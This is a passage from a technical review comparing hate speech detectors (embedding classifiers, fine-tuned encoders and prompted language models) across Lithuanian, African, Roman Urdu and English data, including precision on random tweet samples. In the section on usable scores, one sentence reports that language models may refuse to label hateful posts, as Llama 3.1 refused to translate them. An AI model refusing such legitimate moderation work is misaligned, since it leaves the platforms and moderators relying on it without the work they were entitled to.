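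Vaičiukynas and colleagues did not fine-tune any encoder on LtHate, so the closest comparison comes from another Lithuanian corpus. In *Exploring Hate Speech Detection Models for Lithuanian Language*, Mandravickaitė, Rimkienė and colleagues (2025) used 27,358 comments, mainly from news portals. Of these, 56 percent were neutral, 29 percent offensive and 15 percent hateful. At least two annotators labelled each comment, and the team dropped comments on which the annotators could not agree, which removed some of the hardest cases from the test.

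The table shows results on the original data, with F1 weighted by class size.

| Model | Accuracy | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LitLat BERT, fine-tuned | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Multilingual BERT, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Electra, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Support vector machine on FastText sentence embeddings | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Random forest on FastText sentence embeddings | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Calling every comment neutral | 0.56 | 0.40 |

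LitLat BERT is an encoder for Lithuanian, Latvian and English. Its accuracy looks slightly lower than jina's 78.8 percent on LtHate, but it had to sort comments into three classes: hateful, offensive and neutral. Kappa partly adjusts for the difference in classes. If LitLat BERT predicted the three classes in their true proportions, its kappa would be about 0.59, almost the same as jina's 0.58. The comments and labelling rules also differ, so the similar kappas do not show that the two methods are equally good.

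Mandravickaitė and colleagues report a higher weighted F1 of 0.85 for multilingual BERT, but this figure is less reliable. In the abstract, they attribute it to over-sampling, which means copying hateful and offensive comments until those classes are as large as the neutral one. Over-sampling alone gave 0.72. The model reached 0.85 when they also added comments altered by replacing words with similar ones. They do not report whether they kept these altered comments out of the test set. If they did not, the model could have been tested on near-copies of its training comments, which could have raised its score.

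The team also tested large language models on a separate set of 150 comments, 50 from each class. A Lithuanian version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters classified 74 percent correctly after fine-tuning, and GPT-4o classified 70 percent correctly with a few examples in its prompt. The difference is only six comments, too few to tell which model is better.

The support vector machine and the random forest are also embedding classifiers, and they did much worse than the fine-tuned encoders. They used FastText, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector, so these results are weak evidence of how current encoders perform.

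Results on RuToxic suggest that current encoders come much closer to fine-tuned models. Dementieva and colleagues fine-tuned RuBERT, a Russian encoder, and report an F1 of 0.83 on held-out comments. The accuracy and prevalence in the later study imply an F1 of 0.82 on the toxic class for CatBoost with frozen e5 embeddings. The test comments differ, and Dementieva and colleagues do not specify whether their F1 is for the toxic class. If it is, the frozen multilingual encoder came within about one point of the fine-tuned Russian one.

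Developers can also fine-tune the embedding models themselves. *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026) fine-tunes the large multilingual E5 and three other encoders on replies, each with and without the preceding comment as input. Vaičiukynas and colleagues embedded each comment alone. A detector built that way cannot recognise a reply such as "Yes, every last one of them" as hateful, because the hate depends on the comment it answers.

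## Embedding classifiers compared with fine-tuned models and large language models

AfriHate (Muhammad et al.) compares an embedding classifier, fine-tuned encoders and large language models on the same posts in 15 African languages.

The team prompted the language models, which means describing the task in words without training the models further. Each prompt defined hateful, abusive and neutral posts and asked for the label of one tweet. Few-shot prompts also included 5, 10 or 20 labelled examples. The team wrote five versions of the prompt and averaged the scores.

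The embedding classifier was SetFit, which adapts a sentence encoder (here LaBSE) on pairs of labelled posts and then trains a small classifier. SetFit users normally count examples per class, so 20 examples could mean 60 labelled tweets across three classes. SetFit cannot use written definitions. For the test without examples, the software generated two training sentences per class, such as "This sentence is Hate".

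### Average scores on AfriHate

| Model | Parameters (billions) | No examples | 5 examples | 20 examples | All training posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SetFit on LaBSE | 0.47 | 37.4 | 43.2 | 53.0 | |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 13.1 | 39.4 | 42.1 | |
| Aya 23 | 35 | 19.2 | 46.3 | 48.9 | |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27 | 37.0 | 57.4 | 58.9 | |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 37.2 | 55.4 | 57.3 | |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 62.7 | 68.7 | 71.7 | |
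| AfroXLMR-76L, fine-tuned on all 15 languages | 0.56 | | | | 78.2 |

With 20 examples, SetFit scores higher than Mistral 7B and Aya 23 and comes within six points of Gemma 2 27B, a model more than 50 times as large. GPT-4o scores far higher than both SetFit and Gemma. The fine-tuned encoder scores highest, but it was trained on 62,466 labelled tweets.

The language models gain most from the first few examples. Five examples raise Gemma 2 27B by 20 points, and the next 15 add less than two. SetFit gains almost ten points between 5 and 20 examples and would probably keep improving with more. A language model has already learned something about hate speech in pretraining, so a few examples mainly show it what the annotators counted as hate speech, while SetFit has to learn the whole distinction from its examples.

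The preprint's text gives slightly different averages from its table, such as 70.8 instead of 71.7 for GPT-4o with 20 examples. The paper calls these scores macro F1, but GPT-4o's are probably weighted by class size, like AfriHate's fine-tuning scores. In Twi, the plain average of GPT-4o's class scores with one prompt is 62.6, while weighting them by class size gives about 76, which matches the 75.9 in the table of averages. Plain averages across the 15 languages would be 74.3 for AfroXLMR-76L and 68.0 for GPT-4o, so the fine-tuned encoder still leads by about six points.

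### Does LaBSE's language coverage explain the spread?

SetFit's scores differ by up to 35 points between languages. The next table gives the scores for each language. SetFit and GPT-4o had 20 examples, while AfroXLMR-76L had all the training posts.

| Language | Among LaBSE's training languages | SetFit | GPT-4o | AfroXLMR-76L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | yes | 74.9 | 84.6 | 91.2 |
| Igbo | yes | 65.2 | 80.8 | 89.9 |
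| Nigerian Pidgin | no | 59.1 | 65.4 | 69.2 |
| Kinyarwanda | yes | 57.4 | 74.9 | 79.6 |
| Yoruba | yes | 56.5 | 77.1 | 74.3 |
| Hausa | yes | 55.4 | 58.3 | 82.2 |
| Algerian Arabic | yes, as Arabic | 54.2 | 78.7 | 63.3 |
| Twi | no | 53.7 | 75.9 | 78.7 |
| Zulu | yes | 50.7 | 71.4 | 86.8 |
| Amharic | yes | 50.1 | 68.1 | 75.3 |
| Somali | yes | 49.0 | 66.4 | 72.3 |
| Xhosa | yes | 46.9 | 66.1 | 86.8 |
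| Oromo | no | 40.9 | 72.3 | 77.6 |
| Moroccan Arabic | yes, as Arabic | 40.5 | 76.2 | 80.8 |
| Tigrinya | no | 40.0 | 59.6 | 77.6 |

Feng and colleagues trained LaBSE on 109 languages, but not on Oromo, Tigrinya, Twi or Nigerian Pidgin. Pidgin takes most of its vocabulary from English, so LaBSE can probably process much of it anyway. SetFit averages 44.9 in Oromo, Tigrinya and Twi, and 54.6 in the languages LaBSE covers.

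Some of this difference may come from the datasets. Swahili, for example, has the highest score with all three methods, so its test set may be easy. Comparing SetFit with AfroXLMR-76L, whose pretraining covered all 15 languages, roughly corrects for this. SetFit trails AfroXLMR-76L by an average of 33 points in Oromo, Tigrinya and Twi, and by 26 points in the languages SetFit covers. Missing coverage may therefore have lowered SetFit's scores by around seven points, although three languages are too few for a firm estimate.

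LaBSE's language coverage does not explain the largest gaps, which are about 40 points in Moroccan Arabic and Xhosa. Its Arabic training text may have contained little Moroccan dialect, but the gap in Xhosa has no such obvious explanation.

If the Tigrinya score is weighted by class size, a program that labelled every tweet hateful would score about 43, three points more than SetFit. SetFit's Tigrinya score also fell from 49.3 with no examples to 40.0 with 20. The classifier without examples may have happened to favour the largest class, which would raise a weighted score.

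### Why GPT-4o does better on hate in Yoruba

A model with a good overall score can still miss most hate speech, so the next table gives F1 on the hateful class alone. The scores come from a single training run for each AfroXLMR-76L model and a single prompt for GPT-4o.

| Language | AfroXLMR-76L, trained on that language | AfroXLMR-76L, trained on all 15 | GPT-4o, 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
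| Yoruba | 6.9 | 11.8 | 53.0 |
| Algerian Arabic | 27.4 | 56.0 | 71.4 |
| Somali | 30.8 | 32.9 | 44.9 |
| Xhosa | 66.2 | 72.0 | 38.5 |
| Zulu | 68.8 | 79.6 | 67.8 |
| Hausa | 80.5 | 72.8 | 40.8 |

Muhammad and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's lead in Yoruba to the shortage of hateful training posts. At most 50 of the 4,060 Yoruba tweets outside the test set are hateful, so a fine-tuned model can reduce its average training error while almost never predicting hate. GPT-4o relies on a definition of hate speech and what it learned in pretraining, so it does not learn from these tweets to favor the non-hateful label.

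Yoruba also has many abusive posts that resemble the hateful ones. One tweet, labelled hateful, insults everyone in the APC, a Nigerian political party. A classifier trained on more than a thousand abusive Yoruba tweets may label this one "abusive" because of the insult, since its training data has too few examples for it to learn that naming a party changes the label. The party probably appeared often in GPT-4o's pretraining data.

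Scarcity cannot be the whole explanation, though, because a model fine-tuned only on Zulu matches GPT-4o despite having about as few hateful posts to train on. The Zulu data's narrower range of targets and the overlap between its training and test posts may explain the difference.

Training on all 15 languages raised the hate score by 29 points in Algerian Arabic, 11 in Zulu and five in Yoruba, but lowered it by almost eight in Hausa. The model trained on all 15 beats GPT-4o on hate in ten of the languages. GPT-4o leads in Kinyarwanda, Nigerian Pidgin and the top three languages in the table.

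### Frozen embeddings on the same data

SetFit fine-tunes its encoder, so its scores do not measure how well frozen embeddings work. Uemura, Zhang and Adelani (2025) tested frozen embeddings in *AfriMTEB and AfriE5* by training linear classifiers on AfriHate in nine languages. AfriMTEB, a benchmark for African languages, also includes tasks such as classifying news stories by topic and finding a sentence's translation among many candidates.

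| Frozen embedding model | AfriHate | News topics | Matching translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingGemma | 45.4 | 59.0 | 12.2 |
| mmBERT | 48.2 | 55.1 | 1.8 |
| BGE-M3 | 50.1 | 72.7 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3-Embedding 8B | 50.8 | 77.6 | 58.3 |
| Multilingual E5, instruction-tuned | 51.5 | 78.8 | 91.4 |
| AfriE5 | 51.7 | 79.5 | 91.2 |
| Gemini Embedding | 55.0 | 76.8 | 88.1 |

The best model on AfriHate is less than ten points ahead of the worst, while scores for matching translations range from 2 to 91. mmBERT, an encoder not specially trained on sentence pairs, can hardly match translations but comes within about three points of multilingual E5 on hate speech. Giving translations similar embeddings evidently does little to separate hate from abuse and neutral posts within one language, though it may be essential for transferring labels between languages.

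The team's own model, AfriE5, provides a more direct test. They trained multilingual E5 further on pairs of English sentences in which one may follow from or contradict the other, and on machine translations of these pairs into the nine languages. After they filtered out poor translations, about 60,000 pairs remained. The training raised the score for judging such pairs by 4.5 points and for sentiment by 3.7. On AfriHate the gain was 0.2 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.2 to 1.4.

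In the same nine languages, SetFit averages 55.3 with 20 examples, GPT-4o averages 72.6, and the encoder fine-tuned on all 15 languages averages 82.6. The frozen embeddings score far below the fine-tuned encoder, but they probably had far fewer labels. The MTEB software used for such benchmarks normally trains its classifiers on a small sample of each class, and it often reports accuracy instead of F1. The embedding results are therefore better evidence about few-shot performance than about an embedding classifier trained on thousands of labels, which did much better in Lithuanian.

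### Prompts, newer models and other languages

The wording of a prompt can change a language model's score considerably. Belay and colleagues compared their encoder with results from *AfroBench* (2023), a benchmark since updated with newer models. These results use the best of five prompts for each model, without labelled examples. On AfriHate, Gemma 2 27B scored 45.5 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 49.0, whereas both averaged about 37 across the prompts that Muhammad and colleagues used. GPT-4o scored 63.5, less than a point above its average across those prompts. The two sets of prompts may differ, but the smaller models seem much more sensitive to wording. Picking the best prompt by its test score also overstates how well a model would do on new posts.

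Even so, AfroXLMR-Social, the encoder that Belay and colleagues adapted to social media, scored higher, at 68.8.

Examples in the prompt also helped in Roman Urdu, which is Urdu written in Latin letters without standard spelling. In *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (2026), Mistral 7B had an F1 of 0.67 with examples and 0.56 without them. Mistral 7B also improved with examples in AfriHate, where it performed very badly without them.

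In *Large Language Models as Detectors or Instigators of Hate Speech* (2025), Ibrahim, Mulford and Batista-Navarro tested models with up to 70 billion parameters on expert-labelled posts in Amharic, Oromo, Tigrinya and English, with balanced classes. The models performed well in English but much worse in the three Ethiopian languages, and larger models did not reliably close the gap.

GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and current language models are much stronger in general, but newer evaluations still show a gap between languages. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that every model it evaluated did better on average in English than in African languages across seven tasks, none of which was hate speech detection. Gemini 2.0 came close to its English results when classifying topics in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic. That is encouraging, but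 a model can recognise that a post is about migrants without recognising that it attacks them.

Developers should therefore test the model they plan to use on labelled posts in the target language instead of relying on GPT-4o's scores. This includes safety classifiers, which are language models already fine-tuned to detect several kinds of harmful content. They need no further training, but their categories may not match a platform's rules, and a classifier that works well in English may not work well in Tigrinya.

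### Training a small part of a large model

Developers with more than a few labeled examples can also fine-tune a large language model. Updating all its weights takes a lot of memory, so they often use parameter-efficient methods. One of these, prompt tuning, trains a short series of vectors and places them before the text. *Beyond Fine-Tuning* compares prompt tuning with prompts written by people.

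Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is another common method. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A, whose product corrects it:

W′ = W + (α/r) BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The constant α scales the correction. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning would change 16.8 million weights, while LoRA with r = 16 trains 131,072, less than 1 percent of that number. A small r also limits how far training can change the model, which may reduce memorisation when there are few labelled examples.

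*Efficient Adaptation of LLMs for Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) fine-tunes models with LoRA on Roman Urdu and compares this with prompting without examples. Its six models include Mistral 7B, Gemma 2B and the much smaller multilingual BERT.

LoRA reduces the computing resources needed to train a model but not those needed to run it, because the model still has all its original weights. But developers can keep one copy of a large model and store a small set of corrections for each language or task.

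### What fine-tuning adds to an embedding model

Developers can also fine-tune an embedding model and its classifier together. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) compared this with training only the classifier. The experiments were in English and focused on implicit hate speech, which uses sarcasm, stereotypes or coded language instead of slurs.

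The study covers four embedding models, including the large multilingual E5 (560 million parameters) and NV-Embed (7 billion). Each model's embeddings feed a small neural network with one hidden layer. The team fully fine-tuned E5 and used LoRA for NV-Embed. The table shows macro F1, averaged over five runs, on test posts from the same dataset as the training posts.

| Dataset | E5, frozen | E5, fine-tuned | NV-Embed, frozen | NV-Embed, fine-tuned |
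|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHC (tweets from US extremist groups) | 72.8 | 79.6 | 79.8 | 81.2 |
| SBIC (Reddit and Twitter posts) | 80.9 | 86.7 | 85.6 | 87.0 |
| DynaHate (posts written to fool a detector) | 75.2 | 86.2 | 83.5 | 90.4 |
| ToxiGen (machine-generated statements) | 80.3 | 82.4 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

Fine-tuning added an average of 6.4 points for E5 and 2.7 for NV-Embed. The largest gains were on DynaHate, where some hateful posts differ from harmless ones by only a few words. Frozen embeddings can miss such small differences.

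A frozen NV-Embed model performed about as well as a fine-tuned E5 on IHC and better on ToxiGen, so in English a larger encoder can sometimes replace fine-tuning. This may not work for African languages. On AfriHate, Uemura and colleagues found that embedding models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did no better than multilingual E5. One of these larger models, E5 Mistral, is built on the same language model as NV-Embed and scored 49.0, compared with 51.5 for multilingual E5.

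Fine-tuning can also make a detector depend more on its training dataset. After training on IHC, E5 had a macro F1 of 62.4 on DynaHate when frozen and 58.9 when fine-tuned. On ToxiGen, however, fine-tuning raised E5's score from 67.1 to 71.3. It improved NV-Embed on both datasets, from 65.6 to 72.6 on DynaHate and from 76.6 to 84.8 on ToxiGen. Most of these scores are far below those for models trained and tested on the same dataset, so fine-tuning did not remove the need for suitable labels.

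Cheremetiev and colleagues also fine-tuned three general language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on IHC. Their macro F1 ranged from 77.0 to 78.4, slightly below that of the much smaller E5. Earlier training on sentence pairs may help an encoder even after fine-tuning, but the models differ in other ways too.

Some errors came from missing knowledge. NV-Embed missed a hateful tweet about the "alt-right", an American far-right movement, and the team thinks recognizing the hate requires knowing what the movement is. The model also scored similar insults differently depending on the group, giving "Jews are stupid" a hate probability of 0.69 and "White people are stupid" 0.53. These problems could be worse in a language whose local groups and political movements rarely appear in pretraining text.

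Fine-tuning would probably help less in most low-resource languages than it did in English, because there is less training data. The four English training sets contain roughly 7,000 to 36,000 posts, while most AfriHate training sets contain between 2,500 and 4,600. In the nine-language comparison by Aluru and colleagues, LASER with logistic regression beat fine-tuned multilingual BERT when there were only 256 training posts.

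### Speed and cost

Cheremetiev and colleagues measured how fast their models ran on an Nvidia H100, a powerful data-centre chip. The last column converts these speeds into the time needed to process a million posts.

| Embedding model | Parameters (billions) | Posts per second | Memory (GB) | Time for a million posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | 0.56 | 1,225 | 12.0 | 14 minutes |
| Stella | 1.5 | 714 | 35.2 | 23 minutes |
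| Jasper | 2 | 616 | 36.0 | 27 minutes |
| NV-Embed | 7 | 184 | 62.4 | 91 minutes |

E5 also fits on a consumer graphics card. The team processed only 8 or 16 posts at once, and larger batches could be faster. Fine-tuning hardly changes the speed, because a fine-tuned encoder has as many weights as a frozen one. Freezing saves time only when several classifiers share the same embeddings.

Few-shot prompting takes much more computation than running an encoder. Suppose that a tweet and each of 20 examples have 60 tokens. An encoder processes 60 tokens per post, while a language model processes 1,260 plus the instructions. A million posts would therefore take at least 1.26 billion tokens and cost at least $1,260 at an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens. Because the instructions and examples are the same every time, a provider can store the result of processing them and charge less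 for reusing it. The language model is still much larger than an encoder. Posts also cost more in languages whose words the tokeniser splits into many pieces.

Training costs matter less at this scale. According to Cheremetiev and colleagues, even NV-Embed can be fine-tuned with LoRA on a graphics card with about 12 gigabytes of memory if the batch size is one. The computing is likely to cost less than native speakers' time, which every approach needs, at least to label a test set.

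### Privacy and usable scores

A platform that uses GPT-4o or a hosted embedding model such as Gemini Embedding has to send its users' posts to an outside company. This may be unacceptable for private messages or illegal under local data protection rules. The platform can avoid this by running LaBSE, multilingual E5 or Gemma 2 on its own computers.

Hosted models can also change or disappear, and the developer then has to test the detector again, whereas a downloaded encoder stays the same until the developer replaces it. Muhammad and colleagues caution that their results with closed models may not be fully reproducible.

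Embedding classifiers and fine-tuned encoders give each post a score, so a platform can move the threshold or send the highest-scoring posts to moderators first. A prompted language model usually returns only a label. Developers can ask it for a number or, if the provider gives access to it, use the probability of the word "hate" as a score. But Cheremetiev and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models' confidence scores were extreme and did not match how often the models were right. If nearly every post scores close to 0 or 1, moving the threshold has little effect. Language models may also refuse to label hateful posts, just as Llama 3.1 sometimes refused to translate them.

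### Choosing an approach

With no labels or only a few dozen, a strong language model is the best starting point if it handles the language well and the platform can afford it. The case for using one is strongest when hateful examples are rare and varied, as in Yoruba. An embedding classifier makes more sense when posts must stay on the platform's own computers, post volume is high, or moderators need a ranking. However, with 20 examples, SetFit was usually too weak on AfriHate to use without human review.

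With a few hundred labelled posts, sometimes a fine-tuned encoder is more accurate and sometimes SetFit or a classifier on frozen embeddings is, so both approaches are worth testing. With several thousand, including at least a few hundred hateful posts, fine-tuning a suitable encoder usually works better. A frozen encoder may still be preferable despite slightly lower accuracy if many classifiers share it or the labelling rules change often.

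The approaches can also be combined. A language model can flag likely hate speech in a sample of posts, and native speakers can check the flagged posts. Their labels could then be used to train a smaller detector for everyday use. The native speakers should also label some posts that the language model did not flag, or the new detector will miss the same kinds of hate speech.

Muhammad and colleagues advise against using any model trained on AfriHate to remove posts automatically. They want native or near-native speakers to review its decisions, because of the high risk of flagging harmless posts.

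## Performance on representative samples of social media posts

Most of the test sets described so far contain a much higher proportion of hate speech than ordinary social media does. Researchers can avoid this by drawing posts at random, but they then have to label tens of thousands of posts to find a few dozen hateful ones. Few studies have used random samples, and detectors performed much worse in those that did.

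### How rarity lowers precision

Suppose that a share p of the N posts in a collection is hateful. A detector with recall r correctly flags prN of them. Its specificity s is the share of non-hateful posts that it passes, so it also flags (1 − p)(1 − s)N posts by mistake. Dividing the correct flags by all flags cancels N and gives the precision:

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)(1 − s))

Manuel Tonneau, a researcher at the University of Oxford, led three studies that measured how common hate speech is in random samples of tweets. *NAIJAHATE* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024) found that 0.16 percent of 30,000 Nigerian tweets were hateful. *HateDay* (Tonneau and colleagues) found an average of 0.7 percent, with 1.7 percent in India. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), which audited Twitter's moderation, found an average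 of 0.29 percent in eight languages.

The table applies the formula to these figures, using the recall and specificity (both 0.81) of the best Lithuanian result in the preprint by Vaičiukynas and colleagues.

| Collection | Prevalence | Precision | False alarms per correct flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| LtHate comments (preprint) | 53.7% | 83% | 0.2 |
| Indian tweets (HateDay) | 1.7% | 6.9% | 14 |
| Average of all HateDay samples | 0.7% | 2.9% | 33 |
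| Tweets in eight languages (2026 audit) | 0.29% | 1.2% | 81 |
| Nigerian tweets (NaijaHate) | 0.16% | 0.7% | 146 |

At a prevalence of 0.29 percent, a million posts include 2,900 hateful ones. The classifier would catch about 2,350 of them and wrongly flag about 189,000 other posts. For half of the flagged posts to be hateful at the same recall, it could wrongly flag only 0.24 percent of non-hateful posts, compared with 19 percent now.

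This calculation illustrates only the effect of prevalence, but a detector's error rates may also change on live traffic. Many neutral comments in LtHate share a subject with the hateful ones, whereas ordinary posts about football or dinner should be easier to classify as neutral. However, recall could fall if people attack groups or use words missing from the training data.

### Nigerian tweets

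The NaijaHate team collected 2.2 billion tweets from 2.8 million users who gave a location in Nigeria. About 77 percent were in English, 7 percent in Nigerian Pidgin, and 1 percent each in Hausa and Yoruba.

To build their training data, Tonneau and colleagues first selected 1,607 tweets using 89 words associated with hate and 45 names of frequently attacked groups. About a third of these tweets were hateful. They then trained a detector on them, ran it on 100 million others, labelled 100 from the highest-scoring tenth and trained it again. Twenty-five rounds of this added 2,405 labelled tweets, about a quarter of them hateful.

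A keyword search can miss most hateful tweets. Only about 6 percent of the hateful tweets in the random sample contained at least one of the search terms, compared with more than 92 percent of those in the keyword sample. The random sample had only about 48 hateful tweets, but the gap is far too large to be a sampling error.

The team tested detectors on held-out posts from each training dataset, on about 2,000 Nigerian tweets that various detectors had scored highly, and on the random sample. Half of the highly scored tweets were hateful. The table shows average precision in percent for some detectors. Perspective API is a Google service that scores text for toxicity.

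| Detector | Labelled training data | Held-out posts | Highly scored tweets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | none | | 60.3 | 3.1 |
| Perspective API | not public | | 60.2 | 4.3 |
| XLM-T | HateXplain (US posts) | 84.2 | 51.8 | 0.6 |
| XLM-T | HERDPhobia (hate against Fulani herders) | 62.0 | 68.9 | 3.3 |
| XLM-R | NaijaHate | 76.7 | 83.6 | 22.1 |
| DeBERTaV3 | NaijaHate | 82.3 | 85.3 | 29.7 |

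The detector trained on American posts had an average precision of 84.2 percent on similar posts but only 0.6 percent on random Nigerian tweets, not far above the 0.16 percent expected from a random ranking. Training on NaijaHate gave much better results, but average precision on random tweets was still at most 34 percent, compared with 83 to 90 percent on the selected tweets.

To study the effect of pretraining, the team also continued pretraining XLM-R on all 2.2 billion Nigerian tweets, producing an encoder called NaijaXLM-T. A second version used only 198 million of the tweets, the same number that XLM-T had processed from around the world, so that comparing it with XLM-T would isolate the effect of Nigerian text. They concluded that adapting both pretraining and fine-tuning to Nigerian Twitter brought large gains.

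The labelled data seems to have mattered more than the pretraining text. XLM-R, which had no extra pretraining on tweets, reached 22.1 with NaijaHate labels, while XLM-T, which did, never exceeded 3.3 with labels from other datasets. The random sample contains so few hateful tweets that differences of a few points between encoders are unreliable. DeBERTaV3's score, for example, has a margin of error of about four points either way.

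### Eight languages and four countries

For HateDay, Tonneau and colleagues collected 20,000 random tweets posted on 21 September 2022 in each of eight languages, and another 20,000 from the same day for each of India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States. They tested Perspective API, up to five popular open-source detectors per language or country, and two language models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23.

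Average precision across these detectors was 9.4 percent on HateDay's random tweets, 40 percent on academic datasets and 87.2 percent on HateCheck's functional tests. Part of this difference is due to the prevalence of hate speech in each dataset, since a random ranking would score about 70 percent on HateCheck but only 0.7 percent on HateDay. The detectors therefore did much better than chance on HateDay, but moderators would still find that most of the posts they flag are harmless.

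High scores on academic datasets could greatly overstate a detector's performance on representative samples. An Indonesian detector released by Aluru and colleagues had an average precision of 90.2 percent on academic datasets but 3.5 percent on random Indonesian tweets. Its training data probably included some of those academic posts.

The next table shows the best result for each language, with its 95 percent confidence interval, and the number of labelled posts in public datasets.

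| Language | Labelled posts | Best average precision on random tweets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| French | 18,071 | 37.7 ± 6.0 |
| Spanish | 34,811 | 34.1 ± 6.2 |
| German | 60,680 | 19.3 ± 5.0 |
| Portuguese | 43,222 | 14.5 ± 6.9 |
| Indonesian | 14,306 | 11.1 ± 5.9 |
| Arabic | 464,260 | 10.2 ± 5.6 |
| English | 590,142 | 10.1 ± 3.5 |
| Turkish | 115,408 | 6.5 ± 3.8 |

The best detectors averaged 23.1 percent in the five European languages and 9.3 percent in Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. High scores in French and Spanish account for most of this gap. Scores in English were no higher than in Arabic or Indonesian, even though English had the most labelled posts. Scores were highest in French, which had fewer labelled posts than every other language except Indonesian. Perspective API had the best score in every language except German. It does not officially support Turkish, but it did better there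 than the only Turkish detector the team found.

In Nigeria, a detector trained on NaijaHate scored 30.9 percent and Perspective API scored 8.6 percent, which again suggests that local training data helps. The annotation guidelines for the two datasets overlapped, which favours the Nigerian detector. However, no detector exceeded 5 percent on Nigerian tweets in the 2026 audit, which lists the same Nigerian detector among those covered. The audit used a narrower definition of hate speech and had only 51 hateful Nigerian tweets, but it is unclear whether this explains such a large drop.

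### Why harmless posts rank so high

Posts that are offensive but not hateful are a major cause of false alarms. On average, they made up 32 percent of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each HateDay sample. In Arabic, English and Portuguese, they outnumbered hateful tweets at the top of the ranking. They use many of the same swear words as hate speech and are much more common in ordinary traffic, so a detector that only occasionally confuses the two will still flag many offensive posts as hateful.

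Many of the neutral tweets near the top quoted hate speech. In one, the user asked whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". Others were replies that might have been hateful, but the annotators could not tell without the conversation. For example, one user replied only that some people were "illegal migrants, they say it themselves".

HateDay also examined hateful tweets that the best detector did not rank in the top 1 percent. Attacks on political groups were over-represented among them in 10 of the 12 samples, and attacks based on gender in 7. Political hate is much more common in most of the samples than in academic datasets, so detectors may have been trained on too few examples of it.

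To test this explanation, the team used cosine similarity to compare the targets of hate in the random tweets with the targets covered by academic datasets. For example, if half of a language's datasets cover race and half cover religion, while half of the hateful tweets attack religious groups and half political ones, the shares for race, religion and politics are (0.5, 0.5, 0) in the datasets and (0, 0.5, 0.5) in the tweets, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.5. Across the 12 languages and countries, this similarity had a correlation of 0.76 with the best detector's average precision. The correlation between the number of labelled posts and average precision was −0.47 and not statistically significant.

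The result supports collecting examples of neglected targets before adding more examples of targets that datasets already cover. But 12 samples are too few to separate the effect of matching targets from the effects of other differences, such as prevalence, which directly affects average precision. Perspective API was the best detector in most samples, and its training data is not public. Gaps in academic datasets can explain its errors only if its training data has similar gaps.

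### The 2026 audit

The audit used more tweets than HateDay, from the same day. Tonneau and colleagues took 30,000 random tweets for each language and country, plus 15,000 chosen with a probability proportional to their likes, replies, retweets and quotes in the first ten minutes. Three people labelled each of the 540,000 tweets.

The audit's average prevalence of 0.29 percent is less than half of HateDay's 0.7 percent, most likely because the definitions differ. HateDay counts attacks on political groups as hate speech, whereas the audit's annotators followed Twitter's policy at the time, which protected characteristics such as ethnicity, religion and gender. In German, 1.0 percent of HateDay tweets were hateful and up to 66 percent of that hate was political. Excluding political hate would leave about 0.34 percent, compared with 0.25 percent in the audit. HateDay's average also includes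 the four country samples, but adding those to the audit's average would leave it at 0.29 percent.

The next table shows the best detector's average precision in each language and its ratio to the score expected from a random ranking. The last column shows how well the annotators agreed on whether tweets were hateful, offensive or neutral, measured by a version of kappa.

| Language | Hateful tweets out of 30,000 | Average precision (%) | Multiple of chance | Agreement |
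|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 31 | 51 | 0.51 |
| Spanish | 97 | 28 | 87 | 0.36 |
| Portuguese | 32 | 21 | about 200 | 0.38 |
| German | 74 | 12 | 49 | 0.62 |
| English | 58 | 11 | 57 | 0.42 |
| Arabic | 76 | 8 | 32 | 0.43 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 8 | 65 | 0.43 |
| Turkish | 151 | 2 | 4 | 0.65 |

Detection failed most clearly in Turkish. The best detector ranked Turkish tweets only about four times better than chance, even though Turkish had the second-highest prevalence of hate speech and its annotators agreed more often than those for any other language. Disagreement over what counts as hate speech is therefore unlikely to explain the result. Arabic and German have almost the same prevalence, so their scores of 8 and 12 are directly comparable, though each is based on fewer than 80 hateful tweets.

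No detector, including OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1, combined high precision with high recall in any language. The team gave GPT-5.1 a definition of hate speech and asked it for a yes-or-no answer on each tweet. It caught a large share of the hateful tweets but flagged many more harmless ones. Because it gave no scores, the team could not test how well it would rank tweets. Newer language models may do better.

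The other detectors were more useful for ranking tweets than for deciding which ones were hateful. About half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2 percent of scores. If moderators read the 32,000 highest-scoring tweets out of a million, they would find about 1,450 hateful ones, or one in 22, compared with one in 345 if they read tweets at random.

These results come from a single day on one platform in 2022. They also cover only widely used languages that had at least one public hate speech dataset, so some low-resource languages, such as Burmese and Tigrinya, are absent.

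None of the three studies tested an embedding classifier, so it is unknown how well one would rank random tweets. Finding out would be expensive because, at a prevalence of 0.29 percent, developers would need to label about 34,500 random posts to find 100 hateful ones.

### How many people would have to read the ranked posts

In a system that combines a detector with human review, the detector ranks the posts and moderators read from the top. The share of all posts they must read is

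share reviewed = recall × prevalence / precision

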